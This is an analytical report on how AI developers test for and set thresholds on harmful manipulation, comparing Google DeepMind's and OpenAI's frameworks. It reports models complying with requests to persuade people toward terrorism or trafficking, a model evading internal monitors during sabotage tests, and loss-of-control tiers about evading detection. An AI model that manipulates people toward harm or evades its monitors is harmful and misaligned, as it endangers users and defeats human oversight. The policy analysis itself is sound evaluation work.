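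Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) reports a highest odds ratio of 3.6 among the belief measures, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and below the alert threshold. The ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying percentages. It could mean that the model raised the share of people persuaded from 10 percent to 29 percent, or from 30 percent to 61 percent. These rises of 19 and 31 points would have very different implications in a threat model. The matching maximums make a sudden leap in persuasiveness between the two models less likely, though the highest of several noisy results is imprecise.

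Google DeepMind reported no new manipulation tests for a smaller model in May. Its *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) relies on the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the grounds that the new model had no meaningful new capabilities relevant to the framework. The company did, however, run extra tests of the new model's cyber skills. Relying on the earlier results is reasonable for efficacy if a generally weaker model is also less persuasive, but it is much less safe for propensity, which depends on how a company trains each model to behave.

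Google DeepMind has since given manipulation more attention. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has about fifteen pages on it, twice as many as on cybersecurity, and includes testing by outside groups. Other developers have also started to test for it. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation as a dual-use capability, alongside CBRN and cybersecurity.

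### Willingness to persuade on extreme topics

A model that can persuade may still refuse to. FAR.AI's *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* introduced a test for this. The tester instructs a model to persuade someone of a position, which may be as harmless as preferring cake to pie or as extreme as joining a terrorist group, and counts how often the model tries. The model isn't talking to a real person, so the test measures its propensity to persuade but not whether its arguments would work.

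In February 2026, Kowal and colleagues reported that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every such request, including requests to promote mass murder and human trafficking. Gemini 2.5 Pro had complied with 35 percent of the requests on the same topics. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 complied with almost none, so developers can evidently train a model not to comply. All of these models now have successors, to which the method applies equally.

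Google DeepMind's own report seems to give a different impression. Outside testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, with an emphasis on malicious use, and found a low overall rate of overtly harmful responses. The two groups' results can both be correct.

The form of the request probably explains much of this. Kowal and colleagues note that leading models refuse virtually every direct request for help with a crime, yet many agree when asked to persuade somebody else to commit it. If most of the 75,000 prompts were direct requests, or questions about extremism, the model would have refused or answered harmlessly nearly every time. If only 1,000 prompts asked the model to persuade someone of an extreme position, and it agreed every time, the harmful rate across the whole test would still be only 1.3 percent. Google DeepMind publishes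 neither the mix of prompts nor the exact rate, so nobody outside the company can check.

The two groups also counted different things. FAR.AI counts any attempt to persuade on a harmful topic, while the outside testers used their own automated classifier to detect overtly harmful responses. A gentle, reasonable-sounding argument for something terrible might count in the first test but not in the second. The outside testers also tested a slightly earlier version of the model.

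A model's measured compliance can depend heavily on the prompt and the reasoning setting. FAR.AI's original instructions told the model that it was taking part in a research study and should persuade "as if your life depends on it". Without those phrases, Gemini 3 Pro complied with 75 percent of the extreme requests. When it was set to reason more before answering, its compliance fell from about 90 percent to about 25 percent. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at every setting, so more reasoning does not reduce compliance in every model.

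The FAR.AI result is the more relevant of the two for a threat model that includes an attacker. A recruiter for a terrorist group sends the kind of prompt that works, not an average mixture, and tries again if the first one fails. If each attempt had an independent 25 percent chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed 76 percent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may refuse some topics every time, but a refusal rate that sounds high can still give little protection against someone who keeps trying.

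Google DeepMind did not design its manipulation experiments to detect this problem. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) explains that the company's research demonstrates general manipulative ability, while other teams test the safeguards on dangerous subjects such as terrorism and child safety. This division of labour makes sense as long as somebody tests how the safeguards handle requests to persuade as well as requests for help. The October report on Gemini 4 Argon has separate headings for the effectiveness of safeguards against cyber and CBRN misuse, but none for manipulation.

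The company's automated tests detected part of the change. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when testers asked it to persuade and when they asked it only to help someone reach a decision. Google DeepMind wrote that it had no evidence of a matching rise in efficacy. It based its decision mainly on efficacy because its threshold concerns misuse.

That choice fits the case of an attacker who can steer the model however he likes, but not that of the widower, whose chatbot does harm through its default behaviour. A developer that wants to cover both cases has to set a separate limit on each measure, so that a good result on one can't offset a bad result on the other.

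### The harm that no experiment may cause

People in these studies risked a few dollars at most, on funds and supplements that did not exist, and the researchers corrected any false impressions before the participants left. Akbulut and colleagues had to protect participants in this way, because it would be indefensible to bankrupt or injure people to find out whether a chatbot can do so. An ethical experiment therefore cannot cause the severe harm that a framework is meant to prevent.

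Extrapolating from a $1 bonus to somebody's life savings is risky, because the experiments could overstate or understate how well a model manipulates people. A depositor with $80,000 in a bank has good reason to check a rumour before acting on it, and she can phone the bank, read the news or ask her brother. Participants had less at stake, and Akbulut and colleagues stopped them from leaving the browser window, partly so that nobody could discover that the campaign groups were invented. For both reasons, the experiments may exaggerate what a model could do outside the laboratory. But the depositor may also be frightened, and frightened people sometimes act before they check. A paid volunteer choosing between imaginary supplements has no such fear for a model to exploit.

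The experiments also leave out many of the people whom manipulation might hurt most. Akbulut and colleagues did not study techniques aimed at vulnerable people, or conversations about mental health, companionship and romance. King writes that Google DeepMind is exploring ethical ways to run tests involving deeply held personal beliefs, where people may be easier to influence. An ethics committee will rightly be slow to let a company test a manipulative chatbot on recently bereaved people. But if the committee refuses, the company will know less about these users than about others, even though it has more reason to worry about them.

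Biology researchers can partly get around the same restriction. They may not help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, but many of the techniques are the same for a harmless organism, and whether cells in a dish grow or die doesn't depend on the purpose of the work. Panoplia Laboratories took this kind of approach in a trial that compared novices with and without language models on physical laboratory tasks relevant to a biological threat. The Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by AI companies, coordinated the trial and helped to fund it. If the novices with a model are no better at an essential step, that is direct evidence about something an attacker would have to do.

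People, unlike cells, behave differently depending on what is at stake. Persuading a stranger to prefer one sleeping tablet over another is not an early stage of starting a bank run. The two tasks call on similar skills, but success at the first may not predict success at the second.

Laboratory trials have weaknesses too. They are expensive and therefore usually small, and novices rarely succeed at difficult work even with help. Suppose each group has 75 people and 5 percent of those with only the internet complete every task. The trial could then reliably detect an improvement only if about 19 percent of those with a model succeeded, nearly four times as many. A biological trial that finds no significant uplift may therefore be as inconclusive as Google DeepMind's comparison of two persuasive models.

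Developers can supplement a biological trial with cheaper tests, but similar tests are harder to find for manipulation. Google DeepMind gives its models multiple-choice questions about laboratory work, which it treats as testing knowledge that is necessary but not sufficient for an attack. A model that fails them probably can't help much, so a low score offers some reassurance without any human subjects. Persuasion has no equivalent body of specialist knowledge, so a model that failed a psychology exam might still be believed by a lonely person who enjoyed its company.

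Researchers could narrow the gap by raising the stakes in steps, as far as an ethics committee allows. They might offer bonuses of $1, $10 and $100, let participants look things up, and measure whether the model's advantage over the flip cards grows or shrinks. If it shrank steadily as the money increased, there would be reason to doubt that the same model could get people to empty their savings accounts. If it held steady up to $100, there would be more reason to worry, but $100 is still far less than $80,000, and funders are unlikely to pay for a test with that much at stake.

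## Setting a capability threshold

In Akbulut and colleagues' finance study, the steered version of Gemini 3 Pro persuaded 65 percent of the people who disagreed with it, while written cards persuaded 35 percent. No experiment can show whether 65 percent is too many, so somebody has to decide beforehand which result would oblige the developer to act. A developer could write a manipulation threshold today that any competent team could test, but could not show from the evidence that the threshold shouldn't be somewhat higher or lower.

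### What a threshold has to do

A threshold is useful if testers can tell whether a model has crossed it, harm grows as models approach and pass it, ordinary useful models stay below it, and the developer acts differently once a model crosses it. Drink-driving limits meet all four conditions. Police can measure the alcohol in a driver's breath, crashes become more likely as drivers drink more, most people stay under the limit after a small glass of wine, and drivers over the limit can lose their licences. Legislators still had to choose the number. For years England allowed 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood and Scotland allowed 50, although alcohol impairs English and Scottish drivers alike.

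It is hard for a manipulation threshold to meet all the conditions at once. A psychology exam would be easy to run, but a higher score need not mean more harm. Harm would certainly rise with "the ability to undermine a democracy", but nobody could test a model for that before release. A limit on persuasive writing in general would be testable and somewhat related to harm, but it would also apply to any model that tutors well.

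### How Astra crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold comes close to meeting all four conditions. The company's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out two ways for a model to reach it. The first is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help. The second is to devise a new strategy for attacking a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

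On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra had. The model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

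Experts then directed Astra at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

Even here OpenAI had to use judgement, because its threshold refers to "many" critical systems and the expert assessments it described covered one browser and one operating system. But Astra did in the test almost exactly what a criminal would want it to do. The browser was real, so an assessor doesn't have to guess whether skill at breaking into a test browser carries over to a real one.

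Crossing the threshold also changed what OpenAI did. Its Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches the lower "High" threshold, and during development as well for a Critical model. In August the company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It also began monitoring every use of Astra with tools, having previously required this only for training and evaluations. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

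OpenAI attributes its two-week pause in reinforcement learning that month to the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra, rather than to the threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke in, because it had underestimated the model's capabilities. A threshold offers little protection if the developer has not noticed that a model is near it.

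OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. By then the model refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards might also stop ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

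OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. So the threshold led OpenAI to delay the model and strengthen its protection, but could not guarantee that the protection was good enough.

OpenAI can reserve the most dangerous cyber skills for verified professionals because few other people need to break into a hardened browser. It could not restrict clear, persuasive argument in the same way, because many ordinary users need it.

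### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold, phrase by phrase

Of the two companies, only Google DeepMind has a current threshold for manipulation, which it calls "exploratory". A model reaches the threshold if it can change people's beliefs and behaviour enough, in the right circumstances, that severe harm would reasonably follow. Before anyone can test a model against this definition, they must make further decisions about almost every important word in it.

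| Phrase | What it leaves open | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| "systematically" | Whether the model must persuade most people, or only have a reliable average effect | A minimum share of people persuaded, repeated across countries and subjects |
| "substantially" | The size of the change and the unit of measurement | A minimum rise in percentage points over a named comparison |
| "beliefs and behavior" | Whether both must change, and which actions count | A costly action that the testers choose in advance |
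| "identified high stakes contexts" | Which contexts, and who identifies them | A list that the company fixes before testing, with a trial in each |
| "over the course of interactions" | Whether five messages are enough, or six months | Repeated conversations, with a follow-up weeks later |
| "severe scale" | How many deaths, or how much money | A stated figure, and an estimate of what happens after the conversation |

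Gemini 3 Pro already meets the first three on a generous reading, since most people would call its 30-point lead over the cards in finance substantial, and it also got more people to stake their bonus. On a stricter reading, which requires a model to persuade nearly everyone it talks to, it is far from meeting them. Google DeepMind does not say which reading it intends.

The decision therefore depends largely on the stakes and the scale. A $1 bonus does not make a high-stakes context, so the company can reasonably deny that its experiments show a model has crossed the threshold, and could keep denying it however persuasive the model became. The word "identified" narrows the threshold further. If the company's list of contexts covers investment and health but not companionship, a model that could befriend lonely people and talk them out of their savings would not meet the threshold until somebody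 added companionship to the list.

"Severe scale" is the hardest phrase to define. Google DeepMind gives no threshold in deaths or dollars in its framework. The framework also refers to "expected" harm, which would be $2 billion for a model that creates a 1 percent chance of a $200 billion banking crisis. An assessor cannot tell whether the company would regard that as severe, because the possible loss is a hundred times the expected loss.

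The company's thresholds for weapons also contain the phrase "at severe scale". A model reaches the cyber threshold when it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at that scale, and the CBRN threshold is similar. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, objects that the company separates its two CBRN levels only by the words "significant" and "severe" and does not explain the difference.

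Vague wording alone can't explain why a threshold for manipulation is hard to set. The company's definition for cybersecurity is also vague, but the company can still use it because its tests include complete simulated attacks. If a model started finishing those attacks, few experts would deny that something important had changed. No result in the manipulation tests would settle the question in the same way.

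A developer could set a more definite threshold. For example, a model might cross it by getting more people than a trained salesperson does to put a $100 bonus into the worse of two funds. The gap would have to be at least 15 percentage points in at least two of three countries, and at least half of the people the model persuaded would have to make the same choice a month later. A team could run that trial in a few months, but it would still have to explain why it chose 15 points rather than 10.

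### Whether the alert threshold is public

Google DeepMind may use test scores, expert opinion or other information to set an alert threshold, its early warning for a Critical Capability Level. An alert threshold for manipulation could be far more precise than the definition of the level itself, because the company can express the threshold in the units of its own experiments.

Google DeepMind has published no value for the alert threshold in its framework or its report on Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below the threshold with a highest odds ratio of 3.6. If the company also expresses the threshold as an odds ratio, it must be higher than 3.6, but readers can't tell how much higher.

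Publishing the values of alert thresholds matters because they can change. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached Google DeepMind's CBRN alert threshold. The company then revised its framework, and the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the revised threshold, even though it did significantly better on one set of biology questions. Google DeepMind describes the revised approach as better calibrated to real-world harm. That may be right, since a model can know more biology without being more useful to an attacker. But outsiders can't judge whether the company corrected a mistake or relaxed a standard without seeing the old and new values.

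Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework explicitly allows the company to update an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the company decides that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant. Some flexibility is sensible when the tests are new, and in biology there may also be a case for withholding details. But a manipulator would gain nothing from learning which odds ratio would concern the company, so it could publish the number and explain any later change.

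### OpenAI's old levels and missing tiers

OpenAI's 2023 framework had a more intuitive scale for persuasion, based on comparisons with people. A model at the "medium" level could write text roughly as persuasive as an ordinary news article. At "high", it would match someone who can change opinion across a country, such as a political candidate. The "critical" level described the model Mowshowitz worried about, which could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests.

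Researchers can test the medium level by giving some readers an article by a journalist and others an article by a model. The high level is much harder to test because a political candidate persuades partly through fame, a party organisation and hours of television coverage, which nobody can give a chatbot in an experiment. To confirm the critical level directly, testers would have to induce people to harm themselves.

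OpenAI rated o1, a reasoning model it released in 2024, as medium for persuasion. This rating marked progress, but only a higher one would have restricted the release. The medium level was so wide that a model could have improved from being as persuasive as an average news article to being as persuasive as the best columnist in the country and still been rated medium. OpenAI would have had no new obligation.

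In April 2025 OpenAI cut its scale to two levels, High and Critical, and tied each to particular commitments, according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. That removed ratings with no consequences, but OpenAI dropped persuasion at the same time, so it did not rewrite the persuasion levels to fit the new scale.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 brought back three levels, which the company calls tiers. In shortened form, OpenAI words them as follows.

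| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Help equivalent to public sources, or material help with known methods | Removes bottlenecks that stop small organisations from scaling up attacks | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems alone, or devises and executes novel attacks |
| CBRN | Little advantage over a search engine, or minor help to experts | Meaningful help to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full production of a biological threat alone |
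| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks below expert level, and deceives only when heavily prompted | Works at roughly expert level and reliably evades several kinds of detection | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and may evade control undetected |
| Harmful manipulation | None | None | None |

The third cyber tier is almost identical to the threshold Astra crossed. The loss-of-control tiers are looser, but testers could at least check whether a model hides its reasoning from a monitor.

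OpenAI's commitments in Europe make the empty row awkward. Measure 4.1 of the EU Code requires signatories to define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Signatories may use other criteria where tiers are unsuitable, but not for the four risks the Code specifies, which include manipulation. A signatory therefore cannot use the field's youth as a reason to omit tiers for manipulation.

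OpenAI may still have complied. The published document is a summary, and the full framework, which only the EU's AI Office can check, could contain a manipulation tier. But OpenAI included the tiers for the other three risks in the summary and describes its whole approach to manipulation as exploratory, so a detailed unpublished tier seems unlikely.

Google, which has also signed the Code, has at least published a capability level for manipulation, and it reports that no model had reached that level as of Gemini 3 Pro. Whether the level can be measured depends on an alert threshold that Google has not published and contexts it has not named. OpenAI's old medium level was in some ways better than what either company has now, because two research teams could have tested the same model against it and expected to get the same result.

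### Why a steady rise in harm leaves the line open

In toxicology, a dose-response curve relates the amount of a substance to the harm it does. Some substances do almost no harm up to a certain dose, and then the harm rises sharply. With others, each extra unit adds about as much harm as the last. For AI, the dose is the model's capability, and the shape of the curve largely determines how much the evidence can help set a threshold.

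A cyberattack has a fairly steep curve because the attacker must complete every stage. In simplified form, if the model has the same chance of success at each of the seven stages and makes one attempt at each:

chance of completing the attack = (chance of completing one stage)⁷

If the model's chance of success at each stage rises from 30 to 50 percent, its chance of completing the attack stays below 1 percent. The same 20-point improvement from 70 to 90 percent raises the chance of completing the attack from 8 to 48 percent. A developer has good reason to set the threshold somewhere before that jump, and experts who disagree about the details will still tend to choose a similar range.

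Real attackers can repeat a failed stage or do it themselves, which makes the curve less steep. There is some choice in every threshold, including those for weapons. But for many small manipulations, the harm is a sum over people rather than a product over stages:

total loss = people reached × share persuaded × loss per person

In the earlier example, an assistant with 100 million users steers some of them into losing $1,000 each. Each extra percentage point of users persuaded adds $1 billion in losses, whether the share rises from 1 to 2 percent or from 11 to 12. Because losses rise at a constant rate, there is no obvious point at which to set the threshold. A developer has to compare the harm a threshold would prevent with the cost of the safeguards, and people who weigh those differently will choose different thresholds even if they agree on all the evidence.

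Manipulation can also cause sudden collapses, as in a bank run, but the missing step is then in the bank's finances, not in the model, and every bank is different. Suppose ten banks would fail at different levels of withdrawals, the first at 3 percent of its deposits, the second at 6 percent, and so on up to 30 percent. Each bank fails suddenly at its own limit, but if a rumour hits all ten, one more fails for every three points by which withdrawals rise. Averaged over many possible targets, the harm again rises steadily.

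A developer needs a threshold even when harm rises steadily with capability, because without one it can treat every small increase as acceptable. The harm at that threshold is as real as it would be if harm rose sharply there. Steadily rising harm doesn't determine where the threshold should be, so the developer should acknowledge that it chose the point and explain why, as legislators do when they set a limit for drivers. A model slightly below the threshold is nearly as harmful as one slightly above it, so safeguards should increase gradually instead of starting all at once.

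Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels, its lower thresholds for significant harm, would suit manipulation because they require proportionate safeguards. The company has not set any for it, although a lower threshold would be most useful for a harm that grows gradually.

### Thresholds without an estimate of harm

A developer can set a threshold without knowing roughly how much harm lies beyond it. Google DeepMind does this for AI research, setting thresholds at levels that in its view "indicate in a holistic sense" a need for stronger protection.

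One of these, the automation threshold, is clearly defined. A model reaches it if it can do all the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost. Although the harm is uncertain, the company kept this threshold and recommends security two grades above the one it recommends for weapons and manipulation.

The automation threshold works because it marks an event people can recognise. Google knows what its research teams do and cost, and it can see whether a model has replaced one. Google also has reason to expect trouble from that point on, since a model that improves AI can help build its more capable successor. The company's other threshold for AI research is less useful. A model reaches that threshold once people have used the model to speed up AI progress "substantially" beyond historical rates, so Google can confirm that the threshold has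 been reached only after the acceleration has begun.

A developer may be able to tie a manipulation threshold to a recognisable event, the point where a model can run an influence campaign from start to finish for no more than a human team would cost. The model would have to find an audience, create the accounts, write the posts and answer replies for weeks. Testers could check for this ability on a closed copy of a social network with simulated users. They wouldn't need to know how many votes or deposits such a campaign would move, just as Google does not need to know how much harm follows from automating a research team.

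This threshold would capture the labour that AI saves a propagandist, which tests of a single conversation miss. It resembles OpenAI's second cyber tier, which addresses the concern that a small organisation can suddenly operate on a large scale. But a model could meet the threshold by running a whole campaign competently and still persuade nobody. The threshold would also miss the widower's case, because his chatbot could harm him without running a campaign.

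### Comparison with skilled persuaders

Another recognisable event would be a model becoming more persuasive than people who persuade for a living. Testers could randomly assign volunteers to talk to either the model or an experienced fundraiser, salesperson or political canvasser, then compare how many changed their minds or acted. The developer would not need to estimate deaths or financial losses, and the public would understand the result. This test would also settle which baseline to use, because everyone already lives with human persuaders.

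Models have already outperformed political consultants and paid persuaders in some experiments, so they may have passed a threshold set at the level of human professionals. A developer that adopted this threshold would have to add safeguards now or explain why being better than a professional at changing minds is harmless, so some developers would prefer not to adopt it.

The comparison also leaves out scale. Suppose a good canvasser wins over 4 percent of the people she talks to, and a model wins over 2 percent. If the canvasser holds 30 conversations a day, she wins over about one person. If the model holds a million, it wins over 20,000, yet it would rank as the lesser danger under the threshold. The threshold is therefore best suited to cases in which one conversation matters a great deal and the attacker could instead have hired a professional, such as persuading an employee to approve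 a payment.

### Risk thresholds

A developer could also state how much risk it will tolerate and work backwards to a capability threshold. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, consider this more principled than choosing a capability directly, but less reliable in practice because risk estimates are so uncertain. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

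For the assistant that steers its users' finances, the calculation would be:

largest acceptable rise in the share persuaded = tolerated loss ÷ (people reached × loss per person)

If the developer tolerates $100 million of added losses a year, and 100 million users would each lose $1,000 if persuaded, the largest acceptable rise in the share of users persuaded is 0.1 percentage points. If each would lose only $100, the limit is 1 percentage point. The developer must then defend its figures for the tolerated loss and the loss per person, which it could avoid doing if it used a phrase like "severe scale" instead.

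An experiment would need about 1.4 million people in each group to distinguish a rise from 10 to 10.1 percent from chance. A company that based its threshold on the loss it was willing to tolerate could therefore end up with one too low for any test before release to detect. It would then have to tolerate more loss, limit how many people the model reached at first, or rely on evidence from real users.

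### Triggers based on reach

Reach is much easier to measure than persuasiveness, and the total loss rises just as directly with reach. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires social networks and other online platforms with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks they create, including risks to elections. A similar rule for chatbots would cover harms that have no attacker, and a company could not avoid it by running an experiment too insensitive to detect an effect.

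A rule based only on reach would treat a harmless translation tool the same as a flattering companion chatbot with as many users. It would also miss a manipulator who needs to reach only the nine members of a company's board. A developer that publishes a model's weights may never know how many people use copies of the model. Reach is therefore better used to decide how much evidence a release needs than to block it. A developer might test an update on a few hundred people if it will reach 10,000 users, and on many thousands if it will reach a billion.

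### Pairing capability with behaviour

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has suggested pairing capability triggers with safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of how a model behaves. The capability result would determine whether a model needs closer attention, and the benchmark would determine whether its behaviour is acceptable. This suits manipulation better than a capability threshold alone. In OpenAI's set of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, two versions of GPT-5 of similar ability behaved as the company wanted 50 and 97 percent of the time. A behavioural pass mark of 90 percent would have stopped the first version and allowed the second.

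A benchmark gives weaker protection against people who set out to misuse a model. An attacker can rephrase a request until the model complies, and anyone with the weights can train the good behaviour away. Developers can also train a model to do well on a familiar benchmark without improving how it treats users, so testers would have to keep some of the test conversations secret and replace them regularly. The capability trigger remains more important for guarding against an attacker, while the benchmark is more important for protecting the widower.

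OpenAI's handling of Astra was already close to this arrangement. The company required stronger protection because of the model's cyber ability, then used tests of the model's behaviour to help decide whether that protection was sufficient. *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5 percent of the requests designed to trick it, but does not give the refusal rate below which OpenAI would have withheld the model.

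## Deciding who must prove what

OpenAI could be fairly sure about Astra because the model had broken into real software. Evidence about manipulation will usually be weaker, so a developer needs a burden of proof, a rule that determines who loses when the tests are inconclusive. In a criminal trial the prosecution bears the burden, so the defendant goes free if the jury still has reasonable doubts. A company that wants to sell a new medicine has to show that the medicine is safe and effective, so inconclusive trials keep it off the market.

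The burden of proof also affects how much evidence a developer collects. Suppose a model needs extra safeguards if it persuades at least 20 percentage points more people than written cards do. The developer tests 100 people in each group, and the model persuades 50 percent while the cards persuade 35 percent. By the usual statistical standards, the model's true lead could be anything from under 2 points to over 28. If critics must prove that the model has crossed the threshold, the developer can release it without the safeguards. If the developer must prove that it has not, the developer must add them. With 1,600 people in each group, the same percentages would put the true lead between about 12 and 18 points, and the developer could meet the burden. A developer therefore has a reason to pay for a large test if it bears the burden, but may be better off with a small test if critics bear it.

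### How developers assign the burden

Google DeepMind accepts the risk from any model that has reached none of its capability thresholds because, it says, such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm. Under this rule, anyone who thinks the model is dangerous has to show that it crossed a threshold. The company requires a safety case only when a model reaches a Critical Capability Level. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

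Google DeepMind takes on the burden of proof when a model is close to a threshold. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, the company explains that it allows a safety margin for uncertainty, including about its threat models and tests. If it cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it labels the model as having reached it and adds safeguards accordingly.

This first happened with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. In August 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* reported that the model could help an attacker at some stages of some CBRN scenarios, but that gaps remained in its knowledge. The company wrote that it needed further study to decide whether the model had reached the critical level. Meanwhile, it released the model with filters against dangerous answers, monitoring for misuse and penalties for abusive accounts, and relied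 on an internal safety case to conclude that these safeguards were enough.

By November, Google DeepMind had concluded that Deep Think was below the critical level, but it had rewritten the definition of that level in the meantime and did not explain which version the later analysis used. Even so, the burden of proof worked much as it should. The company added protection while it was unclear whether the model had reached that level, and its experts had specific gaps in the model's knowledge to investigate.

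OpenAI has also treated models as over a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had reached it, even without direct evidence. It treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it. Under the Preparedness Framework, however, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that reviews test results, can conclude that a model is below a threshold if its scores on automated tests stay under preset levels. Neither approach helps with manipulation, because OpenAI has no threshold for it.

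### Applying "cannot rule out" to manipulation

Google DeepMind has a manipulation threshold and recorded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it. That finding is hard to reconcile with the company's own safety margin, which is meant to allow for weak threat models and tests. Google DeepMind calls its research on severe manipulation "nascent", so the margin should be wider for manipulation than for CBRN. Yet the company added safeguards because of doubt about Deep Think's biological knowledge and did not do so for manipulation, although the doubt there was greater and the test was too small to detect even a large improvement.

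Nobody knows how many people a model has to persuade before severe harm follows, so nobody can tell how far an alert threshold should be below the level at which severe harm begins. The company could reply that Gemini 3 Pro came nowhere near its alert threshold, but that is a good answer only if the threshold is low enough.

Larger experiments would reduce the error that comes from testing too few people, but even a trial with a million volunteers who each risk $1 would not rule out a bank run. A developer that strictly applied "cannot rule out" to manipulation would have to treat every capable chatbot as over the threshold, including those it released years ago. The developer could then no longer use the label to identify which models need more care.

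The consequences would be milder at Google DeepMind than this suggests. Under its current framework, a model at the critical level for manipulation needs the same security as one at the critical level for CBRN or cyberattacks, plus safeguards and a safety case that an internal body accepts before release. A company that already secures its models against the other threats would mainly have to add protection against manipulation and explain in writing why it is enough. OpenAI's Critical thresholds have a much heavier consequence, because the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. "Cannot rule out" is a reasonable trigger for requiring an explanation and moderate safeguards, but not for stopping work on every chatbot.

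A developer can also lighten its burden of proof by narrowing what it has to rule out. For example, it may be able to rule out, with reasonable confidence, that a customer could use its service to start a run on a medium-sized bank through direct conversations, even though it cannot rule out severe harm from manipulation in general.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

Decision theory offers a way to avoid asking for certainty on either side. Suppose a precaution costs C and would remove a fraction r of a loss L. The developer pays C whatever happens. If the loss would otherwise occur with probability p, the precaution saves p × r × L on average, so it is worth taking when:

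p > C ÷ (r × L)

Suppose a precaution against cyberattacks costs $20 million and would halve a loss of $200 billion. It is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above one in 5,000. An expert who expects a loss of $100 billion would take it only if the probability were above one in 2,500. Two experts who disagree about the size of the loss can still agree to act if both put its probability at around one in 100.

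Estimates of L can be much further apart for manipulation. One assessor might count only the money that users lose to fraud and estimate $100 million. Another might include damage to elections and to trust in public institutions and estimate $200 billion. To justify the same $20 million precaution, the first assessor needs a probability above 40 percent and the second needs one above 0.02 percent. Even if they agree that the probability is 5 percent, the first will reject the precaution and the second will approve it. They can use the formula to see that they disagree about what counts as a loss, but not to settle that disagreement.

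The formula also assumes that a loss either happens or doesn't. A chatbot that flatters a billion people will almost certainly harm some of them, but the total harm is uncertain. The probability is close to 1, so the developer has to compare C with r × L directly. The fraction r is uncertain too, since training a model not to appeal to guilt would prevent little harm if the model persuades people mostly with facts.

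Cheap precautions can be justified despite these disagreements. A manipulation test large enough to detect a 5-point gain would cost about $64,000. It would be worth running if it had more than a 0.64 percent chance of leading to a change that removed a tenth of a $100 million loss, so even the assessor who counts only fraud should approve it.

### Precaution and its critics

One reason to put the burden of proof on developers is that they can test a model before anyone outside has access to it. Another is that they earn the profits if the release goes well. If critics bore the burden, they would have to prove harm with data that the developer holds. A mistaken release can also be harder to undo than a mistaken delay, because a company can end the delay but cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Kowal and colleagues add that models are cheap enough for a political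 campaign to target hundreds of thousands of social media users individually.

A strict precautionary principle forbids anything that might cause serious harm until someone proves it safe. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that such a principle forbids every option, because precautions can cause serious harm too. For example, a developer that made its AI model less persuasive might leave more people with false beliefs. Thomas Costello and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2024 that conversations with a chatbot reduced participants' belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months.

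Suppose a health service offers a chatbot to a million people who have refused a vaccine, and the chatbot persuades 5 percent of them to have it. If new safeguards make it duller and it persuades only 4 percent, 10,000 fewer people will be vaccinated. If the disease would kill one in 1,000 of those people, the safeguards will lead to ten deaths, which C has to include.

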